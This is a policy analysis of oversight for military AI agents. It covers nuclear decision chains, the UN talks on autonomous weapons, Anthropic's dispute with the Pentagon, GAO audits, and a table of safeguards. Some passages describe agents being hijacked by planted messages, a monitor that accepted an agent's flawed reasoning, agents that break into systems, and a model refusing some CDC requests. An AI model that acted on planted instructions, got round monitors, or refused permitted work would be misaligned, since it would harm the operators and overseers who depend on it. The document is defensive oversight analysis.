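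Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are weaker than they look. The 2024 Biden–Xi statement is not binding, and it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that leads up to it. An early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the published version didn't mention nuclear weapons.

Information for nuclear decisions comes from many sources. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. Shanahan therefore worries about AI that nobody thinks of as nuclear. For example, an agent in a conventional headquarters might summarise radio traffic and leave out a sign that an enemy unit is only on exercise. An analyst could then use the summary in a regional assessment, which a briefer could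 use to advise the president. Everyone in the nuclear chain of command would be human, but none of them would know that an agent had shaped the advice.

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, and a president would know when to ask for the original evidence. But the disclosure would have to stay in every later version, and people tend to drop such notes when they shorten a document. The rule would work better if the software added a label that staff could not remove.

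Neither country can check whether the other is keeping its promise. Satellites that photograph missile silos can't show whether a language model wrote part of a warning report. The commitments may still be useful inside each government, because an officer who objects to a new system can cite them. They don't require anyone to slow down. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" while remaining subordinate to people.

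### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has spent several years drafting a text on autonomous weapons, which its drafts describe as weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. The drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which states would provide partly by limiting what kinds of target a weapon may attack, for how long and over what area.

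The phrase "context-appropriate" would suit AI agents well, because the right amount of control depends on the task. But the description doesn't cover an agent that recommends a target for a person to attack, and neither does the Pentagon's directive.

States met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss a possible basis for an agreement, according to Travers's *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states wanted new law. The talks collapsed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November after an all-night session. The conference adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's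 report. The summary blames Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

All 128 parties to the convention must agree on a text, which would be difficult even without a determined opponent. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting it, the chance that all would accept would be about 28% (0.99^128). Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. That treaty could be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States probably wouldn't.

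### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier could in principle refuse to allow uses that no government rule forbids. Anthropic tried this in 2026. Its contract terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

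In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and Hegseth's January strategy required similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might spy or sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

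The Pentagon holds that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argues that a company can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Another worry is that a restriction might stop a model from working in the middle of an operation. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court found no sign that Anthropic had intended this, and the company worked to fix it.

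Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions and says it never objected to a particular operation. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. For example, agencies can buy some commercial data about Americans without a warrant. An AI agent could combine those purchases into a record of one person's movements far more cheaply than human analysts could, so the law may allow more surveillance than the public expects. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

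The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a proper chance to respond, and exceeded its authority under a law on supply chain risks. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only justification. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

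On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had also stressed the unpredictability of models like Claude at the hearing in May. Unpredictability is a reasonable concern, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors.

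The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by 5 December.

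Anthropic's refusal was a weak check on what the armed forces do with AI. The Pentagon already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so one company's objection could not stop a use that its competitors would accept. Anthropic also relied on its customer to keep to the terms, and in June its chief executive still didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A company could make its limits harder to break by training the model to refuse, but the D.C. Circuit treated fear of such interference as a good reason to exclude a supplier.

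The refusal brought a private contract negotiation into public view, and two courts have examined the government's reasons. It also showed other companies how much business they could lose by objecting. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

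There are good reasons not to give suppliers a stronger veto. Voters can't remove a company's executives, who might next forbid something most people support. If Congress wrote limits on domestic surveillance into law, they would be more legitimate and would cover every supplier. Until then, a company that declines to sell for a particular use and explains why at least tells the public that the law permits that use.

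### Whether anyone carries out the rules

Two 2026 audits by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, suggest that the Pentagon lacks the staff to apply even its existing policies. Neither audit was mainly about AI agents.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June, examined the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether new weapons work before the forces rely on them. Hegseth ordered the office's reorganisation in May 2025, and it lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight".

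The middle tier of acquisition is a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps to field new equipment sooner. In fiscal 2024 the Pentagon's test office received $10.6 million specifically to expand its oversight of these programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110, or about 14%, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the armed services could use fast-track routes to get around independent testing.

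The other 95 or so programmes may still be tested, because each service has its own testers, but those testers work for the organisation that wants the weapon. The figure is also a poor guide to how many agents go unreviewed. Most of the fast-track programmes may have nothing to do with AI, and the Pentagon often buys software through other routes, such as the prototype contract for Thunderforge. It would be more useful to know how many agents are in service and how many of those outside testers have examined, but no such count appears to be public.

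The second audit, which GAO published on 14 October, covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A working council is supposed to help the department's parts solve problems together. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out who does what, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

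The office that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (also reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Three people can write guidance and answer questions, but they can't closely follow 378 uses of AI, or 126 each. The Pentagon accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to define the council's role and to deal with the staff shortage. The auditors also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out their earlier recommendations on AI.

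The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. In four cases, officials said none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and in three they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

These answers don't establish what share of Pentagon systems break the rules. The auditors selected the cases, and even in a random sample of ten, four positive results would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. A system can also be safe without paperwork that mentions the principles. The officials' uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because an official who knows a project well enough to answer for it should know whether anyone will monitor it once in use.

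### Safeguards for each kind of work

The table below lists suggested safeguards for each function. Several of the safeguards come from the six agencies' guidance, but matching them to functions is a matter of judgement, and a particular task may need more or less than its column shows.

| Safeguard | Office work and logistics | Classification and vetting | Intelligence, planning and target nomination | Cyber defence and attack | Missile defence and nuclear warning |
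|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the agent | Head of the office | Official with legal power over the decision | Commander who answers for the result | Cyber commander; defence secretary for attacks | Defence secretary; president for nuclear warning |
| Least privilege | Can read and draft, but not pay or send | Can read files, but not change a marking or a clearance | Can read sources, but not edit the target database or command weapons | Named networks only, with access that expires | Can read a copy of sensor data, but not command weapons |
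| Approval of irreversible steps | Large payments and reports to Congress | Every release of a secret and every refused clearance | Every target, with conflicting evidence attached | Deletions and any step outside the named networks; for attacks out of contact, before release | Any use of force outside preset defensive modes; no agent role in nuclear launch |
| Time to review | Sample checks | As long as a human's draft decision would get | A minimum per target, set by exercises | None for steps staff can reverse; full review before an attack | Review of the rules in advance, since crews may have seconds |
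| Independent tests | Past orders and documents | Error rates for each type of case | Planted errors, with the real reviewers | Outsiders who try to hijack the agent | A long trial beside the existing system, with no influence on it |
| Logs | Requests and changes | Sources behind each decision | Sources used and sources left out | Copies that the agent cannot alter | Every reading and alert |
| Shutdown | Any supervisor | Any supervisor, with the old process ready | Watch officer, with staff who can work without it | Operator, or automatic expiry when out of contact | Crew, with the older software ready |
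| Incident reports | To the head of the office | To an inspector general | To investigators outside the chain of command | To outside investigators and the owners of any system harmed | To Congress, including false alarms |

No strong public evidence from trials on military agents supports any of these safeguards. The civilian evidence is strongest for independent tests, because outsiders have repeatedly found faults that developers missed, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did with published defences against hijacking. It is therefore worth paying for a tester who doesn't work for the supplier and can adapt the tests to the system.

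The argument for least privilege is strong, and some indirect evidence supports it. If an agent has no password for the target database, a hijacker can't use the agent's account to change that database, however persuasive the planted message is. Defences that depend on the model itself have failed, which is a reason to prefer limits of this kind. Written limits also helped in Anthropic's reruns, though they might not restrain every model. The drawback for military work is that an agent with narrow access may miss a warning in a file it can't read, such as the 2019 note about the school in Minab.

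Human approval can stop errors, but the share that people catch has varied widely between experiments. Approval works better when the reviewer has independent evidence and enough time, though nobody has measured how long people need to review a target list properly. Software that approves each action is not a sure replacement, since Anthropic's version would have allowed most of the actions in one of its cases.

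Logs have been useful after incidents, as in the USS Vincennes inquiry and Anthropic's reassessment of its models' break-ins. They are less reliable for prevention, because a monitor that reads them may accept the agent's mistaken reasoning, as Anthropic's monitor did. Investigators also need a log of what an agent could have read but didn't, and keeping one takes more storage and may expose secrets.

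The case for naming an authorising official is mainly legal and moral. Accountability had mixed effects in the experiments on supervisors, so naming an official may not prevent mistakes. But it makes it harder to blame the most junior person afterwards, and it gives someone senior a reason to ask for test results before authorising.

There is less evidence on how well shutdown works than on the other oversight rules. An office assistant is easy to switch off, but a headquarters that has cut the staff who did the work by hand may be unwilling to switch off its agents, and nobody outside an air-gapped network can send a command to an agent inside it. An armed force could cheaply test how much a headquarters depends on its agents by turning them off without warning during an exercise and measuring how long staff take to produce a usable plan. For agents on air-gapped networks, it would have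 to confirm on a closed test network that every copy deletes itself on time.

Incident reports have helped when someone outside the command could read them. The published findings on Patriot identified faults that the armed forces could fix, but after the strike on Minab the command under investigation held the report for months. Requiring each report to go to Congress and an outside inspector at the same time as it goes to the command would prevent that, and investigators could still remove secret details from the published version.
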